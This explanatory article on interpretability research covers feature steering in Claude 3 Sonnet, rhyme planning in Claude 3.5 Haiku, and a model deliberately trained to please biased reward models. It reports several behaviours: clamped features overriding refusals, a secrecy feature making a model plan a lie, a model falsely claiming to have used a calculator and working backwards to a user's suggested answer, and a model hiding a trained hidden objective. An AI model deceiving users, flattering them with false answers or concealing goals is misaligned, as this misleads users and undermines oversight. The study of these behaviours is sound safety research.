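# Feature steering and planning in Claude models

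## Finding and amplifying concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet (2024)

Feature steering changes what a language model writes by altering its internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights (the numbers learned in training). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made the method widely known in May 2024 with Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that steered most conversations towards the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team reported a related result about planning. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse, candidate rhyme words are active inside it before it starts a line, and changing the active word changes the line.

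Both results bear on whether a model's goals are localised, meaning that a small, identifiable set of features, layers or positions carries them. If so, someone could in principle find a goal and swap it for another while leaving the model's abilities intact, which researchers call retargeting. A goal might instead be spread through the network, so that any edit either does little or damages a lot else. Golden Gate Claude cannot settle this on its own, because a bridge is not a goal. It is still the natural place to start, since if researchers could not find and change something as simple as the concept of a landmark, they would have little hope of doing so with a goal.

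### Tokens, layers and superposition

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats. Claude is a transformer, a stack of layers that each process every token position. Each position has a running vector, called the residual stream, which each layer in turn reads from and adds to.

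Information in such a model flows only forward through the text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, illustrate this with the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The model's activity at "bar" cannot reflect which kind of bar the writer means, because the words that show this come later. For the same reason, a model that prepares for a later word must hold that preparation at a position it has already reached.

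Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so single neurons are a poor place to look for a concept. The usual explanation is superposition. A model has many more concepts to represent than its vectors have dimensions, so it stores them as directions that are almost at right angles to one another. High-dimensional spaces have room for a great many such directions. A feature is a direction that tends to be active when one recognisable concept is present, and it usually involves many neurons. Researchers have to know the direction before they can read the concept from it.

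### The sparse autoencoder

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to search for these directions in Claude 3 Sonnet. An SAE is a small second network that learns to rewrite the model's activity as a sum of a few features from a very large set. They took residual stream vectors from the middle layer, partly because they expected abstract concepts there and partly because the residual stream takes less computation to work with than the neurons.

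For a vector $\mathbf{x}$, the SAE first computes an activity for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature can be switched off completely. The SAE then tries to rebuild the original vector from the $F$ features:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{b}$$

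Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, and $\mathbf{b}$, like $b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ above, is a learned constant. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small, on average over many vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2 \right]$$

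The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The sum penalises activity, which pushes the SAE to reconstruct each vector from few features, and $\lambda$ (5 in this work) sets the weight of this penalty relative to the squared term. The sum includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions to compensate.

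The SAE learns features without a predefined list of concepts. People or another language model then label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and describing what those passages have in common.

The team trained SAEs of three sizes, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features never fired over a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million that did. For 82% of the features that the team checked in the smallest SAE, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation with the feature above 0.3, so most of these features did not simply duplicate a neuron.

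### Clamping and Golden Gate Claude

The passages that activate a feature give evidence about what the feature responds to. To learn what it does, researchers have to change it and watch the output. Templeton and colleagues split the residual stream vector into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error. They held one feature at a chosen value $\alpha$ in the reconstruction, added the error back untouched and let the later layers run on the result. Because the reconstruction is a plain sum, this amounts to

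$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \left(\alpha - f_i(\mathbf{x})\right)\mathbf{d}_i$$

The researchers clamped features, which means they held a feature's activity at a chosen value at every token position. Clamp values are usually given as multiples of the feature's highest activity on the SAE's training text, so "5×" means five times that maximum. Clamping doesn't change the model's weights, so Claude 3 Sonnet runs normally once the clamp is removed.

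One feature in the largest SAE responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge, in several languages and in images, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the team clamped the feature to 10× its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic then made a version with this feature amplified available online for 24 hours. When users asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic produced this behavior without hidden instructions or extra training, and presented it as a sign that its researchers were beginning to understand how such models work.

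A less famous example, arguably more relevant to goals, involves a feature that is active when code performs addition. The team gave the model a short program that multiplies 1 by 2, clamped the addition feature to 5×, and asked for the output. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its arguments. It added correctly, so only the operation had changed. Retargeting would need roughly this pattern, though the example shows it only for a single step in a toy program.

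Clamping a feature typically produced interesting effects only at values outside the range the feature reaches in ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because a concept normally activates several related features together, while clamping changes only one of them. At extreme values, such as 100×, the model typically stopped producing coherent text and might repeat one token indefinitely.

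### Features closer to conduct

Some features concern how the model behaves, not just what it talks about. In one test, the team asked the model to forget a word. A transformer cannot do this because the word is still in its input, but the model replied as though it had. Just before that reply, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the team clamped this feature to 2×, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget it. Clamping a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer.

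Two features with different meanings corrected the same falsehood, which suggests that several features can influence the model's honesty, rather than that a single feature controls it. Templeton and colleagues also do not report how often either clamp works on other prompts.

Another feature responds to dialogue and to the idea of an assistant, and the team speculates that it plays an important part in Claude's persona. With this feature clamped to −2×, the model answered "Who are you?" by calling itself a person who was there to help, instead of introducing itself as an AI made by Anthropic.

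Clamping could also override trained behaviour. With a feature for scam emails clamped at 10×, the model wrote a request for a million dollars that it would otherwise have refused to write. With a feature for hatred and slurs at 20×, the model alternated between writing racist abuse and condemning itself for it. Training against such text evidently still had an effect elsewhere in the network, despite the clamped feature.

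### How many features carry one concept

The "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is one of several features that are active when the model reads the bridge's name. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features were that one and four others, which respond to the word "bridge" in many languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

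The number of features for a concept also depends on the SAE. The smallest SAE had one feature for San Francisco, which split into two in the middle-sized SAE and into eleven narrower ones in the largest. The model was the same each time, so there is no clear count of San Francisco features in it. Someone trying to change everything the model represents about the city would have a different list of features to edit with each SAE.

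Other concepts had no feature. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. More common concepts were more likely to have features. The team estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary of around a billion working features to get its own. A model can still know a concept that lacks a feature, since it can pick out New York City, for example, by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". Failing to find a feature for a goal would therefore be weak evidence that the model lacks that goal.

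It is also hard to tell which of the active features matter. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a question that required it to get from the basketball player Kobe Bryant to the capital of California, then switched off each active feature in turn. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect on the answer. The California feature affected the answer but ranked 97th by activity. All of these results come from one layer, and the team believes that many features are spread across several. Anthropic's later cross-layer transcoders address this problem.

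### The October 2024 evaluation

The examples so far are demonstrations, most of them on one prompt. Five months later, Anthropic's researchers published a more systematic test, *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). They took 29 features from the 34-million-feature SAE, most of them related to social bias, politics or neutrality, and steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each at strengths from −20 to 20. They measured general ability with two question-answering benchmarks, MMLU and PubMedQA. They measured bias with BBQ, a benchmark covering nine kinds of social bias, and with multiple-choice questions on abortion and immigration.

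The model's capabilities held up reasonably well for all 29 features at steering strengths between −5 and 5, and dropped steeply beyond that range. If the scale is the same as in the earlier work, the 10× used in the bridge example is well outside this range. In one example from the appendix to *Evaluating Feature Steering* (Durmus et al., 2024), the model was asked to complete a sentence about a nurse with the "gender bias awareness" feature at strength 12, and it rambled about men in elementary teaching.

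Within the range, steering changed the behaviors it targeted. Raising an anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50%. Setting a feature for multiple perspectives to 5 reduced the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, with no loss of accuracy on the bias benchmark.

Steering also had unwanted side effects. Moving the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, even though the feature does not necessarily fire on text about age. The anti-abortion feature raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigrants taking jobs raised them by only 3.9%, so choosing between the two by label would have meant picking the one with the smaller effect.

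Durmus and colleagues also found spillover when they ran the same questions with written instructions instead of steering. The model gave anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when told to hold generally pro-abortion-rights views, and 51.45% of the time when told to hold generally anti-abortion views. Some of the spillover therefore probably comes from how the model associates political positions with each other, and a cleaner set of features would not remove it. The measurements were fairly rough, with ten sampled answers per question, and steering also altered how the model processed the question itself.

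### Comparisons with prompting and other methods

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic made a small comparison between SAE features and other ways of steering. They built the other steering directions from one or two example texts per concept, and in five of seven cases only the SAE feature worked. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison on two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and gave the other methods 144 training examples per concept. They tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in each model. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. Another language model scored each answer separately from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one made the overall score zero.

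| Method | How it works | Mean score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A written instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tuning through a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Adds one direction, learned from labelled examples | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Adds the average activity with the concept minus the average without it | 0.239 |
| SAE | Adds the direction of the feature labelled with the concept | 0.165 |

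This is a poor result for SAEs, but its implications for localisation are less clear, because ReFT-r1 also pushes along a single direction at a single layer and scores more than three times as high. Directions that steer fairly well seem to exist, but the SAE, or the procedure for labelling its features, often failed to supply them. However, for every steering method, a stronger push made the model worse at following the instruction.

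Later researchers have mostly blamed the choice of feature. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measure both how well a feature's activity matches its associated tokens and how well those tokens match its effect on the output. Features that scored high on the output measure steered much better than features that only responded to the concept. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 70.7% of the Gemma-2-2B features with reliable descriptions of both input and output promoted something different in meaning from what activated them. They give the example of a feature that fires on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely". Picking several features by rank does not solve the problem either. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), some random subsets of the top candidates steered better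 than the top-ranked set.

More careful feature selection narrows the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen matched the features of Gemma-2-9B to the topic tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, and tuned the strength separately for each feature. On several forums, SAE steering then matched the LoRA score from AxBench, though prompting still did better. They also found that filtering by output score made only a modest difference, which is slightly at odds with the result of Arad and colleagues. They describe steering as "controlled damage" that is more useful for research than for products.

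A replication on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, came closer than these tests to repeating Anthropic's demonstration, with the Eiffel Tower in place of the bridge. The usable range of steering strengths was very narrow and varied with the prompt. Asked "Who are you?", the model said it was a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. Asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11. The best setting was about twice the feature's highest ordinary activity, far below the 10× of the bridge example. It is unclear why Claude 3 Sonnet could be steered so much more strongly. Even at its best setting, the steered Llama model scored 0.44 on the AxBench scale, while the same model scored 1.67 when simply told to mention the tower.

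Clamping worked better than adding the direction, and settings that discourage repetition also helped. The search had found 19 Eiffel Tower features, spread across all seven layers that had an SAE, but steering eight of them together worked only marginally better than steering one. The features may be largely redundant copies. If so, one is enough to push the concept into the model's output, but removing the concept would probably require finding them all.

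## Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku (March 2025)

Writing a rhyming couplet is slightly closer to pursuing a goal than talking about the Golden Gate Bridge. The second line has to make sense and end on a word that rhymes with the end of the first, so the choice of last word constrains the rest of the line.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model of the time, writes rhyming couplets. They had two hypotheses. One was that the model improvises, writing most of the line without regard to the rhyme and looking for a word that fits both sound and sense only when it reaches the end. The other was that it plans, picking a candidate last word before starting the line and then choosing the other words to lead up to it. Both methods could produce the same couplet, so a reader cannot tell from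 the poems which one the model uses.

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the team set out to show that the model did not plan. They expected to find two parallel paths to the last word, one to make it fit the meaning and one to make it rhyme. This makes it less likely that they found planning because they were looking for it.

### Building an attribution graph

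An SAE describes a model's activity at one layer, but it does not show how one feature leads to another. To trace those links, the team used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes in detail. The two main parts of a transformer layer are attention, which moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes information within each position. The CLT is a network of features trained to stand in for the MLPs.

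Each CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the activities of that layer's features are

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right)$$

JumpReLU works like ReLU but also turns small positive values into zero. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up what the features at that layer and all earlier layers write to it:

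$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the following loss, where $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$ is the real MLP output and $\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}$ joins together everything that feature $i$ writes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} - \mathbf{y}^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\,\lVert \mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

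The two terms serve the same purposes as in the SAE's loss. The tanh function levels off, so a further increase in a feature that is already strongly active adds little to the penalty. The penalty is therefore closer to a count of the active features.

The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. Because a CLT feature can write to many layers, it can replace a whole chain of near-copies. In a smaller research model given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, which a CLT collapsed into features at the first layer. This makes the graph much easier to read, but if the real model does pass the concept from layer to layer, the CLT hides that.

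For each prompt, the researchers then built a copy of the model with CLT features in place of the MLPs. They froze the attention patterns at their values in the real model and added an error term wherever the CLT's output differed from that of the MLPs. These steps guarantee that the copy gives exactly the same output as the real model on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

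Freezing attention makes the direct influence of one feature on another a simple product. If the source feature $s$ has activity $a_s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target $t$ on this prompt, the influence is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

and the total input to $t$ is the sum of these influences. An attribution graph draws the active features, prompt tokens, error terms and outputs as nodes, with the influences as arrows, and traces back from a single output token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The researchers prune the graph to its most influential parts, which typically removes nine in ten nodes and about 20% of the behaviour explained, and then group features with similar roles by hand.

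The graph describes the copy, so it provides only hypotheses about Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues tested these by changing features in the real model. They suppressed a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual activity, or injected one that had been inactive. They settled their labels and groupings before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. But their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. The couplet is therefore evidence of what can happen inside the model, but little evidence of how often it happens.

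Some of the intervention effects also follow from the method. The researchers apply a change up to a chosen layer and hold the MLP outputs there at their altered values. If the graph has feature A directly exciting feature B, then suppressing A is almost bound to lower B, because the experiment uses the same fixed connections as the graph. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the effects further along are the real test, and Lindsey and colleagues put the most weight on changes in the model's output. Even there, caution about the size of the effects seems right, because Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers and used the one that gave the largest effect.

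### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The prompt contained a request for a rhyming couplet and the couplet's first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude 3.5 Haiku took the most likely token at each step and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The team traced the graph back from "rabbit" and found an important group of features active on the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second. If the model had been improvising, features for rhyme and features for meaning should have come together at the end of the second line. Features on the word "it" excited features for words that rhyme with "it", which in turn excited features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then supported features at the last position of the second line that promote saying "rabbit".

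A planned-word feature is a feature like these, which is active for a word the model may use later, and the newline is the planning site. Planned-word features seem to be the ordinary features for those words, so a researcher trying to change a plan can inject any word that has a known feature. This also makes plans harder to detect, because an active "rabbit" feature might only mean that the text is about rabbits. With attention frozen, the graph can show that information moves from the newline to the end of the line, but not why the model attends to the newline.

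### Changing the planned word

In the first experiments, the team kept the second line through "starving" and changed features at the newline, so the model wrote only the ending. Later they repeated the interventions but had the model write the whole second line, and drew 500 samples for each intervention. The table lists the most likely endings that *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports for both cases.

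| Change at the newline | Ending, after "His hunger was like a starving" | Last word, whole line rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% | it 30%, gift 1% |
| Suppress both, inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
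| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme, inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% | glee 14%, see 5% |

With the line fixed, the results fit the graph well. Suppressing "rabbit" moved nearly all the probability to the other candidate, "habit". Replacing the rhyme sound produced "chimpanzee", which fits the new sound and still makes sense as something that could be starving. The rhyme changed but the line still made sense, which is roughly what one would expect if the model represents rhyme and meaning separately.

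The team also tested steering at each token position, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit", injecting "green", and measuring the probability that the line would end in "green". Only steering at the newline had an effect. This is the study's most direct evidence that the plan is localised, but the comparison is slightly uneven. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the newline, so steering elsewhere injects "green" without suppressing the original plan. The test also covered only one word swap in one poem.

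Forward planning requires only that a word represented in advance affects whether the model goes on to produce it. In backward planning, the word must also shape the words leading up to it. To look for this, the researchers drew a second graph, for the word "like" in the middle of the line. It included the same "rabbit" features on the newline, which excited features for comparisons ending in a noun, and those features promote phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and let the model continue from "His hunger was", it wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". "Like" doesn't rhyme with anything here, so its dependence on the "rabbit" features is hard to explain if the model deals with the rhyme only at the end.

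Letting the model rewrite the whole line gives further evidence of planning. The partial line "His hunger was like a starving" can't sensibly end on "green", and the three most likely endings with that word had a combined probability of only 41%. When the model could write the line from the start, it ended on "green" 73% of the time, even though the team injected the feature at a third of the strength. It wrote lines such as "freeing it from the garden's green", in which the earlier words prepare for the last one.

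The whole-line results are less clear-cut for "rabbit". Anthropic's public account describes the model switching to "habit" when researchers remove "rabbit", which is true of the single example shown. Across 500 samples, though, "habit" fell from 34% to 26% of endings, while endings in "it", such as "he quickly nabbed it", became more common. Even without steering, "rabbit" and "habit" together account for only 56% of the lines. The two plans that the team steered clearly contribute to how the model ends this couplet, but many endings must arise in some other way, or through features that the experiments didn't steer.

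### Beyond one couplet

Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote of a meadow's "verdant green" or of "a lone white rabbit". In a project report on Manifund, a site where researchers seek funding, one group objected that Anthropic had offered a single piece of evidence from a single prompt, which is a little harsh given the test on 25 poems.

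But the 25 poems test something narrower than the couplet does, because they show that the model will usually write towards a word that a researcher supplies, not that it had chosen one itself. Neither "green" nor "rabbit" rhymes with "light", so the injected word overrode the rhyme the model would otherwise have followed. One line printed among the successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

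Lindsey and colleagues found features for the model's own planned words in about half the poems they investigated. For the other half, they suggest that the CLT may lack features for the words in question, or that the model may not always plan. The figure of one half is consistent with either explanation. Features can be missing, as the London boroughs example showed for Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers claim planning only for the examples they present, but think it is likely more widespread.

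### Planning or prediction

A sceptic could accept all the findings about the newline and still deny that the model has a plan. The "rabbit" features may be only the model's forecast of its own text, with no effect on what it writes, just as people often guess a poem's next rhyme without affecting the poem.

Lindsey and colleagues reply that the model holds several alternatives at once and that pushing it towards one of them changes what it writes. The first point is weak evidence of planning on its own, since a forecast can also cover several outcomes. The second is much stronger, because suppressing a mere forecast should have left the line as it was, yet the wording began to differ several words before the rhyme.

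It is unclear how much the features do at their ordinary strength. The team had to suppress "rabbit" to −10 times its usual activity, although switching it off might seem the more natural test. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that such large factors are necessary because an intervention captures only part of the mechanism. That seems plausible, but it makes the size of the effect a poor measure of the feature's normal role. The steered model did write a different, well-formed line, which suggests that the intervention did more than damage the output. Mere damage would probably have looked more like the output of Claude 3 Sonnet under extreme clamping.

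In the experiments, candidate rhyme words become active and influence the line, which does not require deliberation. The experiments do not show the model drafting a line for each candidate and comparing the results. Lindsey and colleagues describe both the forward and the backward planning as basic.

A model can plan in this sense while still writing one word at a time. The LessWrong discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* includes a smaller example from Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research. When asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To choose "An" over "A", it must already have settled on a word that begins with a vowel. Predicting the next word well sometimes depends on a later word, so training rewards looking ahead. In the same discussion, one of the researchers guessed that models plan like this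 quite generally, for instance in Python code, where a function's return type can come before its body.

A rhyme word is an unusually easy plan to find, however, because the model already has features for single words. Lindsey and colleagues doubt that a fixed set of features could represent more complex plans. They presume features can combine to do so, but do not say how.

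## What Anthropic's researchers conclude about internal goals (2024–2026)

A rhyme word is a target that lasts for only one line. People who ask whether researchers can change a model's goals usually mean goals that shape what the model does across many conversations. Researchers can locate a concept and change it, as they did with the Golden Gate Bridge. The couplet is decent evidence that they can also do this with a plan for the next few words. Anthropic's researchers have done much less to test whether they can do it with a lasting goal, and the closest they have come is with a goal that their colleagues trained into a model on purpose.

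### Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search

The boldest version of the claim predates both of Anthropic's results. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) proposed that developers with good enough interpretability tools could align an AI system directly. They would find the system's internal concept for what they want it to pursue, such as what the user intends, and the internal search process it uses to work out how to reach its goals. Then they would set that search to aim at the chosen concept.

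Retargeting assumes that the system has a concept matching the intended target and has learned a general-purpose search, which can look for ways to reach any goal. If both assumptions hold, retargeting would solve inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal its developers chose, but not outer alignment, the problem of choosing the right goal. Wentworth doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

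In the Alignment Forum discussion of *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, critics mostly disputed the assumption about search. One argued that a trained model cannot feasibly consider huge numbers of plans, so most of its skill will lie in heuristics that suggest a few good ones, and those heuristics may suit only the old goal. Another said that the chess engine Stockfish's endgame tables would be useless if someone changed its aim from winning to having as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance is a useful guide whatever the destination. Wentworth also took people's ability to figure out quite arbitrary tasks at work as a sign that they have some kind of retargetable process.

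The dispute is about what training produces, so resolving it requires experiments. *Searching for Goals* describes one on a small agent in a toy environment. The agent had partly retargetable reflexes but no retargetable long-horizon reasoning. One such agent is weak evidence about language models, but the result suggests that a system can respond to an edited goal without having a search process to retarget.

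The rhyme experiments partly fit Wentworth's picture. Injecting "green" at the newline changes the target, and the rest of the model mostly writes towards it. However, the researchers did not identify a search process, and a single word is a very small target. Nobody at Anthropic appears to have publicly endorsed Wentworth's proposal, so readers seem to draw the connection themselves. Anthropic says its interpretability team aims to explain models' behaviour and identify problems that are hard to see from outside, which is closer to inspecting goals than to rewriting them.

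### "A precise, surgical change"

Anthropic's May 2024 announcement of Golden Gate Claude probably did the most to encourage the idea that a model's goals can be swapped in and out. The company called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. That is a fair description of clamping, but it describes the effects much less well, given the spillover Anthropic measured five months later. In the announcement, Anthropic also mentioned features related to deception and criminal activity, and said it hoped further research of this kind could make models safer.

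Templeton and colleagues found features for secrecy, for biding one's time and for treacherous turns. When they clamped the secrecy feature to 5×, Claude 3 Sonnet planned a lie to the user in its written reasoning. A model needs some representation of secrecy just to follow a spy novel, so this result doesn't establish that they had switched on a hidden bad goal. The team warned against reading much into the mere existence of such features, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. They also wrote that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety", only that many plausibly could be.

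### Working backwards from a suggested answer

By March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues were using bolder language, writing that models represent future goal states and "use these goal representations internally to select for goal-maximizing behavior". They based this on two examples, the couplet and an arithmetic problem.

The arithmetic problem required cos(23423), which Claude 3.5 Haiku cannot calculate directly. When the prompt contained no hint, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The attribution graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so the model was probably guessing, although the method could have missed something. In another version, the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the user's answer required a cosine of 0.8. The model gave that value, although the true one is about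 0.755.

In the graph, features for the suggested 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 led to features for dividing 4 by 5, which promoted the digit 8. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's steps consistently led to the new one. They repeated this with a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which the model can work out. The model always reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested, though with some second-guessing.

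The model plans backward here as it did in the couplet, but toward a number instead of a rhyme. The "goal" is an answer that the user supplied a few lines earlier, and it stops mattering once the response is finished. If anything lasting is involved, it is whatever leads the model to justify the user's answer instead of admitting that it cannot calculate the cosine. The graph does not show this because the method freezes attention. Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that features for sycophancy or for using hints may be involved.

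### A model trained to please reward models

A better test of a lasting goal comes from a model that Samuel Marks and colleagues trained to have one. The goal concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give high-scoring ones. A reward model can be biased, giving high scores for things that don't improve an answer. According to Lindsey and colleagues' summary, the training data included fictional documents about an Oxford study that had found such biases, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to act on some of the biases and penalised it for mentioning them.

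The model also started to act on biases that the documents described but this later training left out, and on new biases described only in the prompt. This suggests that it had learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models, not just a list of habits. That strategy is much closer to a goal in the ordinary sense than a rhyme word is, because one aim produces different behaviour in different conversations.

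Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features on this model. The training text included the fictional documents but no conversations between a user and an assistant. In that text, one feature was active almost exclusively on passages about the fictional study or its biases. The researchers then presented each of 100 short questions and statements both as a dialogue and as plain text. The feature fired in all 100 dialogues and in one of the 100 plain-text controls. That control was a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of the biases concerns poems. Five other features related to the biases fired in 19% to 100% of the dialogues and in at most 3% of the controls.

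The researchers had not expected the features to be active in conversations unrelated to the biases. They think training most likely tied the biases to the assistant character as a whole because that was the simplest option available. They suggest that looking for other features tied to the assistant in this way could reveal a model's most ingrained characteristics.

The researchers also suppressed the bias features and looked at the answers.

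| Request | Behaviour | Directly trained? | Normal | Bias features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A one-line poem | Adds a rhyme about the poem itself | No | about 48% | about 12% |
| The top law schools | Advises calling 911 if the user sees a crime | No | 42% | 6% |
| The top law schools | Urges the user to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| The best ingredient for soup, in one word | Answers "Chocolate" | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

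Each law-school figure comes from 50 sampled completions. 98% of completions before the intervention and 6% after it gave irrelevant civic advice of one kind or the other. In this example, a small group of features accounts for most of the goal's effect.

The soup example is less clear because the bias features contributed only weakly to "chocolate". Features for ingredients such as herbs and aromatics contributed more. These are active in ordinary recipes and, in this model, promote "chocolate" directly. Training had apparently created a separate tendency to produce "chocolate" alongside the general goal. Suppressing the bias features was still enough to change the answer, but as with "rabbit", this doesn't show how much they normally contribute.

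Direct training doesn't seem to explain why some behaviours get their own pathway while others rely on the general goal. Marks and colleagues also trained the advice to vote directly, and it disappeared completely.

So the goal was partly localised. This is a problem for retargeting, because someone who replaced the contents of the bias features with a better goal might get a model that pursued the new goal and still recommended chocolate soup. The researchers also only weakened the goal, whereas retargeting would require replacing it with another.

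The test was also favourable. Marks and colleagues had planted the goal deliberately, the fictional documents spelled out the biases, and the CLT learned its features partly from those documents. A goal that arose by accident would probably have no such documents behind it. Later work removes some of this advantage, though it still studies a deliberately planted goal. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had AI agents investigate the same model with a tool that describes its internal activity in words. These agents found the root cause of the model's misbehaviour more effectively than agents using baseline methods, and they could do so even when neither they nor the tool had seen the data that caused it.

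Lindsey and colleagues see "a very significant likelihood" that their method would miss the computation that matters, and say that finding nothing wrong in a model should only very modestly reduce concern that it is dangerous. Anthropic added in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. Understanding the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours, so the method is poorly suited to following a goal through a long task.

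### Editing what newer models represent

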